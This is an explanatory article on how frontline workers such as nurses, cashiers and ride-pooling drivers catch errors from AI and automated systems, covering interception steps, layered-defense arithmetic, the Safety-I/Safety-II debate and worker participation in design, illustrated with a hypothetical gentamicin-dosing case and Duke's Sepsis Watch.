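# Frontline workers as the last line of defense against AI failures

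## What it means for a frontline worker to catch an AI failure

In discussions of AI safety, frontline workers are the people who act on an AI system's output, or work beside the system, where it affects patients, passengers, claimants or customers. They include nurses, hotline screeners, pilots, drivers and branch managers. Few of them helped design these systems or write the rules for supervising them, yet they are often the last people able to stop the harm when a system fails. Lawmakers also count on human intervention. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. How much safety this oversight provides, and whether the right people are doing it, is in dispute.

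In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders from patients' electronic records. The system drafts an order for 460 mg of gentamicin for an 81-year-old man with a serious infection. Doctors dose this antibiotic by body weight, and too much can damage the kidneys. The dose is right for the weight in his record, 92 kg, and a doctor approves the draft along with thirty others. The nurse who comes to hang the drip sees a thin man who cannot weigh much over 50 kg. She holds off giving the dose, weighs him (54 kg), finds that the recorded weight is four years old, and phones the doctor, who changes the order to 270 mg.

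The nurse is the frontline operator. The error began long before her shift, in the specification, meaning the decisions people make before deployment about what a system should do, what data it should use, and what counts as an error. The people who specified this system had it use the latest weight on file, however old, and did not define a stale weight as an error. The doctor who approved the draft did not notice the problem. Hospital policy makes the approving doctor responsible for checking AI drafts, so the doctor was the designated overseer, the person whom a law, contract or procedure names as responsible for human oversight.

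An override is a person's decision not to follow a system's output. The nurse made one when she held the dose, and the episode counts as an interception because she and the doctor then corrected the error before it did harm. If she had hung the drip, the wrong dose would have been a non-intercepted error even if it had not damaged the man's kidneys, since the term covers every error that reaches the person it can harm. If the scales had read 92 kg after all, her decision would have been a false override, which is an override of a correct output, and it would have delayed the antibiotic for the man's infection.

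*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally", so organisations have to assign people to it and train them. One person can hold two roles, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects its reports. The nurse caught the error while doing her nursing work, so her catch was not oversight under this definition unless the hospital had also given her an oversight role.

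### The four steps of an interception

To fully catch an AI failure, a worker has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, have the authority to act, and report the failure so that somebody can fix its cause. Reporting matters even after the worker has acted and the patient is safe, because the same failure could harm the next patient.

A worker may fail to notice an AI error because the cue never reaches her or because she overlooks it. Gaube and colleagues treat access to the cue and attention to it as separate preconditions, and the two failures have different remedies. A pharmacist who checks the gentamicin order from another building cannot see that the patient is thin. A nurse with too many patients may not look at him even when he is in front of her.

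Diagnosis is hard because many wrong outputs would be ordinary for another patient. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 clinicians and support staff at three Sydney hospitals that used the same electronic record system. Some said nurses struggled with errors the system had introduced because they had to work out from the prescription on the screen what the doctor had intended. If a doctor picks the wrong line of a drop-down menu, the resulting order looks like any other. A worker can hold a dose because she feels uneasy about it, but she needs some idea of what is wrong to persuade anyone to change it.

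Gaube and colleagues count skill, willingness and whether any intervention is workable at that moment as part of authority, along with permission. A right to refuse does little good if the doctor does not pick up the phone. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices on having a second person verify high-risk drugs, lists deference among the common reasons that such checks fail, meaning that one person senses an error and the other talks them out of it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call oversight "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently.

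Staff who catch an error may still not report it. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024) found in *Paediatric medication incident reporting* that staff at two Australian children's hospitals had detected 580 potentially serious prescribing errors, but the incident system held reports of only 25. Without a report, the people who maintain the software may have no way to learn about a fault. "You don't have anything that can alert you," an informatics pharmacist told Kinlay and colleagues. When clinicians did raise a problem, the informatics team could sometimes redesign the system, for example by adding a warning for doctors who try to prescribe a second blood thinner. If the gentamicin nurse tells only the doctor, the stale-weight rule stays in place for every other patient.

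Each step depends on the one before it, so strength at one does not make up for weakness at another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review of US food-aid payments, assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they fix 64% of the detectable errors. Perfect flagging would raise that only to 80%, and would not help with the kinds of error the AI cannot detect.

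### The arithmetic of layered defenses

The nurse was not the hospital's only protection. Safety engineers speak of defense in depth, and often picture it, after the psychologist James Reason, as slices of Swiss cheese: every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the layers miss errors independently of one another, the number that get through is a simple product:

$$\text{non-intercepted errors} = N \times e \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

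Here *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share of them that are wrong, and each *m* is the share of errors that one layer misses. If *e* includes only errors that would harm someone if they got through, the product is the number of harmful errors that get through. One layer can make a large difference. ISMP cites a pharmacy where a double check caught 95% of dispensing errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%.

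Suppose the AI in the invented hospital drafts 10,000 orders a month and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A software dose check misses 30% of errors, a pharmacist misses 40%, and the nurse misses half. Then 200 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12 errors a month reach patients, so the three layers together remove 94% of the errors even though each is mediocre alone.

Combining safeguards offers less protection when their failures are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. The paper is about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, but the same arithmetic applies to other kinds of safeguards.

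Real layers fall somewhere between. Let half of the hospital's 200 errors come from a wrong entry in the patient's record, such as the old weight, and half from other causes. Keep each layer's overall miss rate as before, but let it vary between the two kinds of error:

| Layer | Misses among 100 errors from a wrong record | Misses among 100 other errors | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software dose check | 55 | 5 | 30% |
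| Pharmacist | 75 | 5 | 40% |
| Nurse who works from the screen | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Nurse who looks at the patient | 10 | 90 | 50% |

If the nurse works from the screen, about 37 errors a month reach patients, three times what multiplying the layers' miss rates predicts, because the software, the pharmacist and the nurse have all relied on the same wrong entry. If the nurse looks at the patient, about 4 get through, even though both nurses would catch 50% of a random sample of errors. A layer's value therefore depends less on how many errors it catches than on whether it catches the ones the other layers missed. Dung and Mai make a similar point about research, arguing that a less reliable technique that fails differently can deserve priority over a more reliable one.

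Layers of checking are more likely to fail together when the same conditions mislead both checkers or when one checker influences the other. ISMP distinguishes errors that originate with one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same miscalculation but may well misread the same label. Someone who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 units of insulin has already supplied the answer. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check.

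A worker who reads an AI's draft before forming a view is not judging independently of the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) describes independence between human and algorithm as an idealized setting in which neither has access to the other's output, and few workplaces are like that. Even when a human and an AI judge separately, they can go wrong on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. Adding a second AI doesn't necessarily help either. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), when one model reviews another's code with no outside specification to compare it against, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone.

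### Counting the errors nobody noticed

The interception rate is the share of errors in a defined set that somebody catches. Caught errors are fairly easy to count, at least where people write them down. But the total must also include errors that nobody noticed, which go unrecorded until a researcher looks for them.

Li and colleagues audited 7,785 patient records and found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors. Of these, 2,224 were potentially serious, and staff had detected 580 (26.1%) of the potentially serious ones. Staff had detected seven of the 40 errors associated with actual harm to a child. Observers also watched staff give medicines and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, none of which had an incident report. A hospital that calculated its interception rate from incident reports would overestimate it, because people can only report errors that someone has noticed.

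Frontline clinicians may find most of the errors that anyone finds and still only a small part of those that exist. This can explain an apparent contradiction in the work of Kinlay and colleagues. Their interviewees said that frontline clinicians detected most of the errors that the record system caused, yet an earlier study at two hospitals had uncovered 493 such errors, only 13% of which staff had already caught.

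The rate also depends on the tools and the method of counting. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) found signs that staff at a children's hospital had detected 9.3% of prescribing errors on paper charts and 17.3% a year after an electronic system replaced them. They relied on evidence in the records, so they would have counted an unrecorded correction as a miss. All these figures concern human prescribing, on paper or with conventional software, but AI-drafted orders pose the same problem.

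Researchers can measure how many errors people catch by planting some and counting how many are found. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this for AI review, since a run of unchanged approvals may mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. Planting gives a known total, though only for errors that someone thought to plant, and the results vary widely. In simulations that ISMP lists, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. In a simulated sepsis case, nurses checking alone caught 9% of dosing errors, while pairs of nurses caught every wrong vial. No single catch rate describes human checking, and the meaning of any published figure, including Lucian Leape's well-known hospital counts, depends on how the researchers found the errors.

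### Why a high interception rate is not enough

A worker who rejects every output catches every error, so the interception rate means little without the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that people override. In the example of 10,000 drafts, a nurse who stops 90% of the errors and 10% of the correct drafts prevents 180 errors and delays 980 good orders. A colleague who stops 60% of the errors and 1% of the correct drafts prevents 120 errors and delays 98 good orders. The first nurse prevents 60 more errors but delays 882 more good orders, and whether that is a good trade depends on the drug.

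Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things here. In the terms of *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), sensitivity is the ability to tell errors from correct output, and the criterion is the amount of evidence a person demands before acting. Rejecting everything lowers the criterion to nothing and leaves sensitivity where it was. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, give the rule for the best criterion. A person should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely on a wrong output as on a correct one, where

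$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{value of accepting a correct output} + \text{cost of a false override}}{\text{value of catching an error} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

With 98% of drafts correct and the stakes equal on both sides, β is 49, a demanding standard. It drops to 1 if catching an error matters 49 times as much as letting a correct draft through. The other layers remove most of the errors before drafts reach the nurse, so in the table's example the odds against a given draft being wrong are about 236 to 1, and she needs even stronger evidence. She can get it quickly by weighing the patient. A quick query is also far less disruptive than a refusal, and Peh and colleagues likewise recommend raising a doubt with the person responsible for the decision when no written rule is broken.

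The false override rate is also hard to measure, because once a worker overrides an output, the organisation may never learn whether the output was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. For example, a nurse might give a wrong dose because the screen shows it, or overlook an allergy because no alert sounded. Laboratory experiments have produced both kinds of mistake.

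### Four views of the frontline

Some people think frontline workers keep automated systems safe because they see things the machine has no access to and make up for its gaps every day. Others go further and argue that workers who catch the errors know where the specification is wrong, so they should help write it and help govern the system afterwards.

Others reject both views and argue that frontline checking gives false assurance, because workers defer to the machine or lack the power to stop it, and their presence lets everyone else relax. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations bring in AI to overcome human imperfection and then appoint the same imperfect humans to supervise it. The remaining view is that machines and better design should catch or prevent the errors, through barcode scanners, hard stops and systems that make fewer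 mistakes. Even ISMP, which defends double checks, calls them "a poor substitute for system improvements".

The dispute is partly about how many errors workers catch out of a total established by a proper search, how many correct outputs they reject, and whether they miss the same errors as the machine. It is also about knowledge and power. What the nurse saw in the thin man might be written into a specification as a rule about old weights. Or it might be tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words, in which case no redesign will capture all of it. It is also unclear whether anyone listens when such a worker speaks up, and whether laws and contracts put her or someone who never sees the patient in charge of oversight.

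## The view that frontline workers keep automated systems safe

Hospitals, power stations and railways all run with faults somewhere in them, but disasters are rare. On one view, frontline workers are a large part of the reason. The physician Richard Cook made this case in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that every complex system contains flaws because removing them all would cost too much and because it is hard to tell beforehand which small ones will combine to cause an accident. The system's safety features stop most failures early. Most of those that reach daily operations are also stopped, usually by a practitioner.

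Cook argued that practitioners protect the system in the course of ordinary work. They keep vulnerable parts of it out of danger, put scarce resources where they expect heavy demand, leave themselves a way to back out, and watch for early signs of change. They usually choose a familiar routine, but sometimes they have to invent one. Cook did not think they supply safety by themselves, writing that it "does not reside in a person, device or department". The nurse who withheld the gentamicin also needed scales, a phone and a doctor who would change the order. Cook gave no counts to support his claim about who blocks most failures.

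The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained fifteen years earlier why automation does not make such people unnecessary. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with process plants and flight decks, she criticised designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove him. Her first irony is that the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in operation. Her second is that the operator still has to do whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate", which can be an arbitrary collection of jobs, with little thought given to how anyone will do them. In the invented hospital, the software calculates the dose, and the nurse has to notice that the record no longer matches the patient.

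Bainbridge supports the view only in part, because she also argued that automation makes operators worse at the jobs it leaves them. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act quickly after an alarm has no time for that. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also asked how a person could check a computer that the plant installed because it makes better decisions than people.

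Her remedies were regular hands-on work or simulator practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Cook similarly held that people learn to recognise hazards through experience of failure.

The gentamicin nurse is better placed to catch failures than Bainbridge's operator, who watches a screen for rare faults, because the nurse's job already requires her to look at the patient. Bainbridge noted that people who control a plant by hand see odd behaviour in the variables their task makes them look at, but may miss it in the rest. Frontline workers are therefore most likely to catch failures in things they already handle. If a hospital redesigns the job so that the nurse no longer handles the patient, she may stop catching those failures.

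Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, built an approach to safety management on the same idea. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) distinguishes work as imagined, the job as designers and managers describe it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out. The approach it calls Safety-I aims to have as few things as possible go wrong. It looks for the causes of accidents and treats people mainly as a hazard, because their performance varies. Safety-II aims to have as many things as possible go right and treats the same variation as a resource. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, describes the contrast as centralized control versus guided adaptability.

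Hollnagel and colleagues argue that in a hospital, work as done can never match work as imagined. Emergency doctors who applied all fifty or more pages of a headache guideline to every patient with a headache would have almost no time left for treatment. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who consulted them continuously would bring the system to a halt. Things go right because people adjust what they do. The same adjustments sometimes combine to cause harm, so managers cannot eliminate them without losing the successes too. Hollnagel and colleagues concede that predictable, well-engineered industries, such as aviation and manufacturing, need few adjustments, so their argument is much stronger for a hospital ward than for a production line.

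### Why a catch leaves no record

People who hold this view can explain why managers often don't notice how much harm workers prevent. In the gentamicin case, the doctor changes 460 mg to 270 mg, the patient receives the right dose, and his kidneys are unharmed. The hospital then has a record of a correct order and an unharmed patient. The edit history shows that a doctor changed the dose, which is routine, and may not give the reason. At the end of the year, the managers see that the AI has drafted 120,000 orders and that very few patients have come to harm, so they conclude that the AI works well.

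The problem is partly how organisations measure safety. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that if organisations count accidents, perfect safety leaves them with nothing to measure. Nobody can prove that a particular precaution prevented an accident, so a hospital that spends nothing on precautions and has no accidents will think it has saved money wisely. People also stop noticing what goes right every day.

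Cook adds that outsiders see practitioners as producers before an accident and as defenders against failure only afterward. A nurse who stops to weigh a patient may look slow in an ordinary week. If she had not stopped and the patient's kidneys had failed, investigators would have asked why she did not look at him.

A written report would keep a record of the error a worker caught, but staff at the two Australian children's hospitals rarely reported the potentially serious errors they detected. There is less evidence that managers then credit the machine. One anecdote comes from *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), a study of supermarket and shop self-checkouts. The manager of a small shop on a US military base had asked for a third employee to replace one who retired. The shop got a self-checkout machine instead, and the general manager joked, "Here's your third employee."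 The joke was about staffing, not safety, but a manager who counts the machine as a worker may overlook the people who keep it running. In a hospital, the same mistake could lead managers to cut the hours of nurses who made the AI look accurate by catching its errors.

### What workers describe

Sociologists have studied invisible work for decades. In a 1999 essay, Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued that people see work through the signs of it that they know how to read. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to drivers who carry out an AI system's decisions. Passengers see the driver and the company sees the system's logs, but neither sees much of the judgment that keeps the ride going smoothly.

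In a 2023 study of two waste-labor sites, Sarah Fox, Samantha Shorey and colleagues called work of this kind patchwork, meaning unrecorded human work that fills the gap between what an AI system is said to do and what it does. The study builds on workplace research by Lucy Suchman, Julian Orr and others. Moradi and colleagues describe three forms of patchwork. Workers do what the machine failed to do, for example by mopping up water that an automatic floor cleaner leaves behind. They watch the machine for breakdowns, or "babysit" it. They also adapt the surroundings to suit it, for example by moving a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up. The people who do this work are often those whose tasks the machine was supposed to take over. The machines date from 2023 or earlier, so the study cannot show how much patchwork current ones need.

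Moradi and colleagues found something similar among cashiers, although self-checkout barely counts as automation, since the customer does the scanning. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 US states, recruiting the first ten through a workers' rights group and a Reddit forum for retail workers. Because these ten might have been unusually hostile to self-checkout, they recruited twelve more through a Facebook advertisement. The two groups gave similar accounts.

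A cashier at a till serves one customer at a time, while a self-checkout attendant may watch four or more machines and usually meets customers only when something has gone wrong. Scales meant to detect theft can halt a purchase because someone moved a bag. Customers get angry, and some are stealing. To avoid a confrontation, cashiers blame the machine, which Moradi and colleagues call scapegoating, or offer a suspected thief excessive help, which they call hyperservicing. The researchers count both as relational patchwork, the work of mending relations with customers that the technology has strained. They suggest that more accurate machines could make this work harder, because a cashier cannot easily blame an alarm that everybody trusts.

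The study by Sohn and colleagues, which they presented in October 2026, is about Shucle, a ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group operates in South Korea. An automated system matches passengers, chooses routes, orders the stops and estimates arrival times. Drivers whom the operator employs carry out its decisions, and passengers rate the rides. The researchers interviewed 16 drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each, 18 to 22 months after the service started in their city, and sorted what they described into four practices:

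- **Anticipating trouble.** When a detour appears on the screen, one driver starts watching the passenger in the mirror.
- **Absorbing frustration.** When the arrival time slips, another apologises "like I'm the one who's late".
- **Explaining the system.** Drivers tell passengers why the route has changed, although they have little training in how the system decides.
- **Adjusting the ride.** Drivers take shortcuts, or let people out near a designated stop instead of at it.

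The drivers mostly dealt with decisions that worked as intended. A detour to pick up another passenger can be right for the service as a whole and still annoy the person already in the car. In these cases the system made no error by its own specification, so the drivers had nothing to intercept. Sohn and colleagues add that the service does not technically need this work to run. Their study supports the claim that automated services depend on people in ways that logs don't record, but it is weak evidence that those people prevent harm.

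Some of the drivers' adjustments made the ride less safe. One driver said they start speeding to make up for accumulated delays. If nothing goes wrong, the trip looks like a success for both the driver and the system. The logs may record a shortcut without the reason for it, so a driver who was trying to help could be accused of breaking the rules. Sohn and colleagues want companies to recognise and support this work, but they warn against turning it into new metrics or surveillance. That makes the view harder to test, because measuring how much the work achieves requires recording some of it.

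### Leveson's criticism of Safety-II

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has been one of the main critics of Safety-II. Her *Safety III* (2020) objected that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She makes the same objection in *Safety-III* (2026), a version about health care. Hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they introduce infection control, and engineers keep people in systems because people are flexible.

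She also finds the phrase "go right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings, and a driver can arrive on time by speeding, so increasing what goes right does not necessarily reduce what goes wrong.

Her most serious objection is that people learn little from success and can draw the wrong lessons from it. A long run without accidents shows only that the system was safe under the conditions so far, but someone who skips a safety step without causing harm may conclude that the step was unnecessary. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a gradual change in how the operator worked, led to a massive overdose.

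Leveson accepts that people can catch failures, but only if the design shows them the problem in time and gives them a way to act. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, and highly trained operators lost both their instruments and the means to respond. She also describes a hospital where a nurse did not give patients a drug they needed before a new type of operation. Earlier operations had not required the drug, nobody had told her of the change, and the electronic record did not make clear whose job it was to give it. Despite her skill, she had no sign that anything was missing. The same thing happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

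Hollnagel and colleagues had responded to part of this in 2015, when they called Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, said that most adverse events are simple enough for the existing methods, and told staff to stay alert to the possibility of failure. That answers the charge that Safety-II ignores what goes wrong, but it does not support their account of what safety engineers do. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain’t What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that what organisations do in the name of Safety-I does not always follow the systems thinking behind it. Leveson may therefore be right about good engineering while Hollnagel is right about what many hospitals do.

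*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the stronger reply that organisations try to control human variation with training, procedures, design and automation, yet few of these measures would work without that variation. For example, someone has to judge when a procedure does not fit the situation. Leveson agrees that people must sometimes depart from procedures, so the two sides are closer on this point than their labels suggest.

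The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A defender of Safety-II can say that a plant that pollutes does not count as a success, because pollution is an unacceptable outcome. But then somebody has to list the unacceptable outcomes before counting the successes, and safety engineers already start with such a list. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the core arguments in this debate and two related ones have hardly changed over the years, which suggests that the issues remain unresolved.

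### What would count against the view

If the errors workers catch go unrecorded, a low accident rate cannot show that workers are keeping a system safe. When workers are the only safeguard, the share of outputs that cause harm is *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the share of outputs with a harmful error and *c* is the share of those errors that workers catch. Suppose a system harms someone once in every 10,000 outputs. The machine might make a harmful error once in 10,000 outputs while the worker catches none, or once in 100 outputs while the worker catches 99% of them. The accident rate is the same in both cases, but the worker adds no safety in the first, and the machine would be dangerous without the worker in the second.

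Telling the two apart requires counting errors before they reach the worker, either through an audit or by planting errors. The view would be weakened if such counts found very few errors for workers to catch, or many that workers let through. It would also be weakened if a hospital cut its nursing hours, kept the same software and saw no rise in harm over a long period. Hollnagel's version also predicts that work will suffer when staff follow the written rules to the letter. If the work went just as well, the rules would have described the job correctly.

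The interview studies can establish that this work exists, what it consists of and why logs don't record it, but they were not designed to run any of these tests and cannot show how much harm the work prevents. Sohn and colleagues set out to identify forms of labor in drivers' accounts. Neither they nor Moradi and colleagues measured harm or compared workplaces with and without the work, and nearly all the cashiers had stayed in the job.

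Workers often cannot know either. One cashier told Moradi and colleagues that after very attentive service, some customers would abandon a cart of expensive goods at the front of the store and leave. Staff assumed that these customers had meant to steal the goods. Perhaps they had, but some may just have been tired of being asked about their projects. The nurse has better evidence, because she can check the dose against the reading on the scales. A hospital can count the errors that nurses catch if someone records them, but a shop would have to guess whether a customer was going to steal.

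## The view that frontline workers should help specify and govern AI

Some researchers, unions and professional bodies argue that frontline workers should help specify AI systems and help govern them after launch. They give two arguments, often without separating them. The first is that workers know where systems fail, so systems will be better if workers help design them. A nurse who has caught several doses based on old weights, for example, knows something about the software that the people who specified it did not. The second is that workers bear the consequences of a system, so it is unfair to impose it on them without giving them a say.

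Either argument can hold without the other. If an analyst could find every outdated patient weight by searching the hospital's records, the hospital would no longer need to ask the nurse about them. But she would still hang the drip and be responsible for it, so she would still have a claim to be heard. A pharmacist who retired last year may know exactly how the system goes wrong, and the hospital would be wise to ask him, but he has nothing at stake.

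The two arguments also lead to different arrangements. A hospital that wants nurses' knowledge should find those who have seen the most failures and listen to them. If it wants fairness, it should let nurses choose their own representatives and give those representatives some power. Only the knowledge argument implies that fewer errors should reach patients when workers help specify a system. The fairness argument also supports giving patients a say, since they bear more of the harm than nurses do, and this goes further than what nurses' organisations usually ask for.

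### From coal mines to newspapers

The idea that designers should consider the people who will work with a machine goes back at least to a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. They described how mechanisation changed the miners' work. Under the older method, a pair or small group did the whole job on a short stretch of coal and adjusted to the roof and the seam as they went. Engineers replaced this with a long coal face worked by about forty men over three shifts. One shift cut the coal, another moved the conveyor and extended the roadways, and a third loaded the coal. If one shift did its part badly, the next had to deal with the problems, and no group was responsible for the whole cycle. Trist and Bamforth linked the new arrangement to low output, absence and stress-related illness.

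They argued that a technology and the organisation of the people who work it depend on each other, an idea now called the sociotechnical approach. They did not propose that miners should design the machinery. In *Organizational Choice* (1963), Trist and other colleagues compared two mechanised coal faces. Each man had a single task on the first face, while the miners on the second shared the tasks and allocated them among themselves. The second face lost about half as large a share of its shifts to accidents as the first. This is direct evidence that worker control can reduce harm, but it comes from one pair of coal faces and concerns control over the work, not over the design of the machine.

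In Norway, unions took up the question of who should control the technology itself. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent object-oriented programming, to study the computer systems that managers were bringing in to plan production. The researchers first planned to write reports for the union, but instead they helped local union groups investigate their own workplaces and counted the union's actions as results. The project produced textbooks and courses, and it led to agreements that gave workers a voice in new technology. The case for it rested mainly on fairness and power, since managers had experts on their side and workers needed expertise of their own.

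The UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, went further by trying to design a system with workers. Researchers in Sweden and Denmark joined with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to develop computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typesetters could do little with system designers' usual technical descriptions, so the team built mock-ups from plywood, paper and cardboard, including a box that stood in for a laser printer. Typesetters acted out their work with the mock-ups and could show the designers what was wrong with a proposal by trying to use it. The methods spread much further than the software, and designers now call this approach participatory design.

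### The cord that stops the line

Toyota gave assembly workers authority while the line was running, whereas the Scandinavian projects sought influence over a system before it arrived. A Toyota worker who sees a defect, or cannot finish a task in time, pulls a cord beside the line. A light comes on and a team leader comes to help. If they solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point, the leader cancels the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops until they do.

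Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls therefore took little more than a team leader's time, so workers can act on only a suspicion. For the gentamicin nurse, the equivalent would be a button that holds the order, gets a doctor or pharmacist on the phone within minutes, and sends a record to the people who maintain the software.

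Workers at Toyota's joint venture with General Motors in Fremont, California, also helped specify the work. They timed one another with stopwatches and wrote the standard procedure for each job, Paul Adler reported in 1993. The plant had reopened in 1984, mostly with workers from a GM factory that had closed there two years earlier. John Shook, who helped Toyota train them, wrote in 2010 that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year. But Toyota had changed the management, training and production system at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord or the stopwatches.

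### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis Watch is one of the best-documented cases of clinicians helping to build an AI tool. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and doctors need to treat it quickly. Every hour, the software estimates the risk of sepsis for each adult in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. A nurse from the rapid response team, which cares for deteriorating patients all over the hospital, checks the results and phones the emergency doctor about each patient who has sepsis or is at high risk. The doctor decides whether to treat.

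Frontline doctors proposed the sepsis project, and their experience changed what the team built. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians also believed that most failures in sepsis care came from missed follow-up rather than missed detection. The team therefore put most of its effort into tracking whether each patient had received the right tests and drugs on time, and had one nurse screen the alerts. Without the clinicians' input, engineers might have focused on prediction and built a more accurate alarm that staff still ignored.

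Clinicians chose the data the model would use and reviewed patients' charts to set the alert threshold. At that threshold, only about one in five high-risk alerts was correct, so the tool depended on people to reject the rest. Two rapid response nurses joined the design work, reviewed successive versions of the screen and commented on the training materials. The emergency department's nursing director helped decide on the workflow, and nursing leaders from across the hospital spent a month helping to settle it.

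Nurses kept some influence after the launch in November 2018. They could send comments through a two-minute survey on the tablet or raise problems at meetings, and a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders decided what to change. For example, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rapid response nurse at first phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team changed the procedure so that the rapid response nurse phoned the bedside nurse directly. When the designers updated the screen two months after launch, frontline nurses and the committee approved the new version before it went live.

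Although the designers had not planned it, the nurses also began reading the patient's full record before phoning a doctor, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. This added a check on the tool by someone who could put its score in context.

The nurses needed the extra information partly because clinical leaders had accepted a model whose scores could not be explained in return for better performance. Nurses then had to defend those scores over the phone. *WIRED*'s *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reported that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The decision may have been right for patients, since a more accurate model could catch more cases. But the leaders who made it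 did not have to make the calls, and the fairness argument is about this kind of imbalance.

*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study for the research institute Data & Society, calls what the nurses did repair work. The tool had upset the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and somebody had to mend them before the tool could be useful. Rapid response nurses did most of this work, which was often hidden and undervalued. They had to judge how to present a risk score to a doctor who outranked them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. The work resembles the patchwork of cashiers and floor-cleaning staff, but at Duke some of the people who did it had helped design the tool.

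Involving nurses in the design did not remove the need for repair. Elish and Watkins write, in a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, that disruptive innovation "will always require corresponding repair work". Participation can make this work visible early enough for a hospital to allow time for it. Duke created a full-time post to work with frontline staff, and in the last four weeks before launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the groups involved.

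Much of this account comes from people with a stake in the project. The team that built the tool wrote the two papers led by Sendak. Madeleine Clare Elish had separate funding for her research, but she co-authored both papers, and Elish (2018) described her fieldwork as part of an ongoing collaboration with the Duke team.

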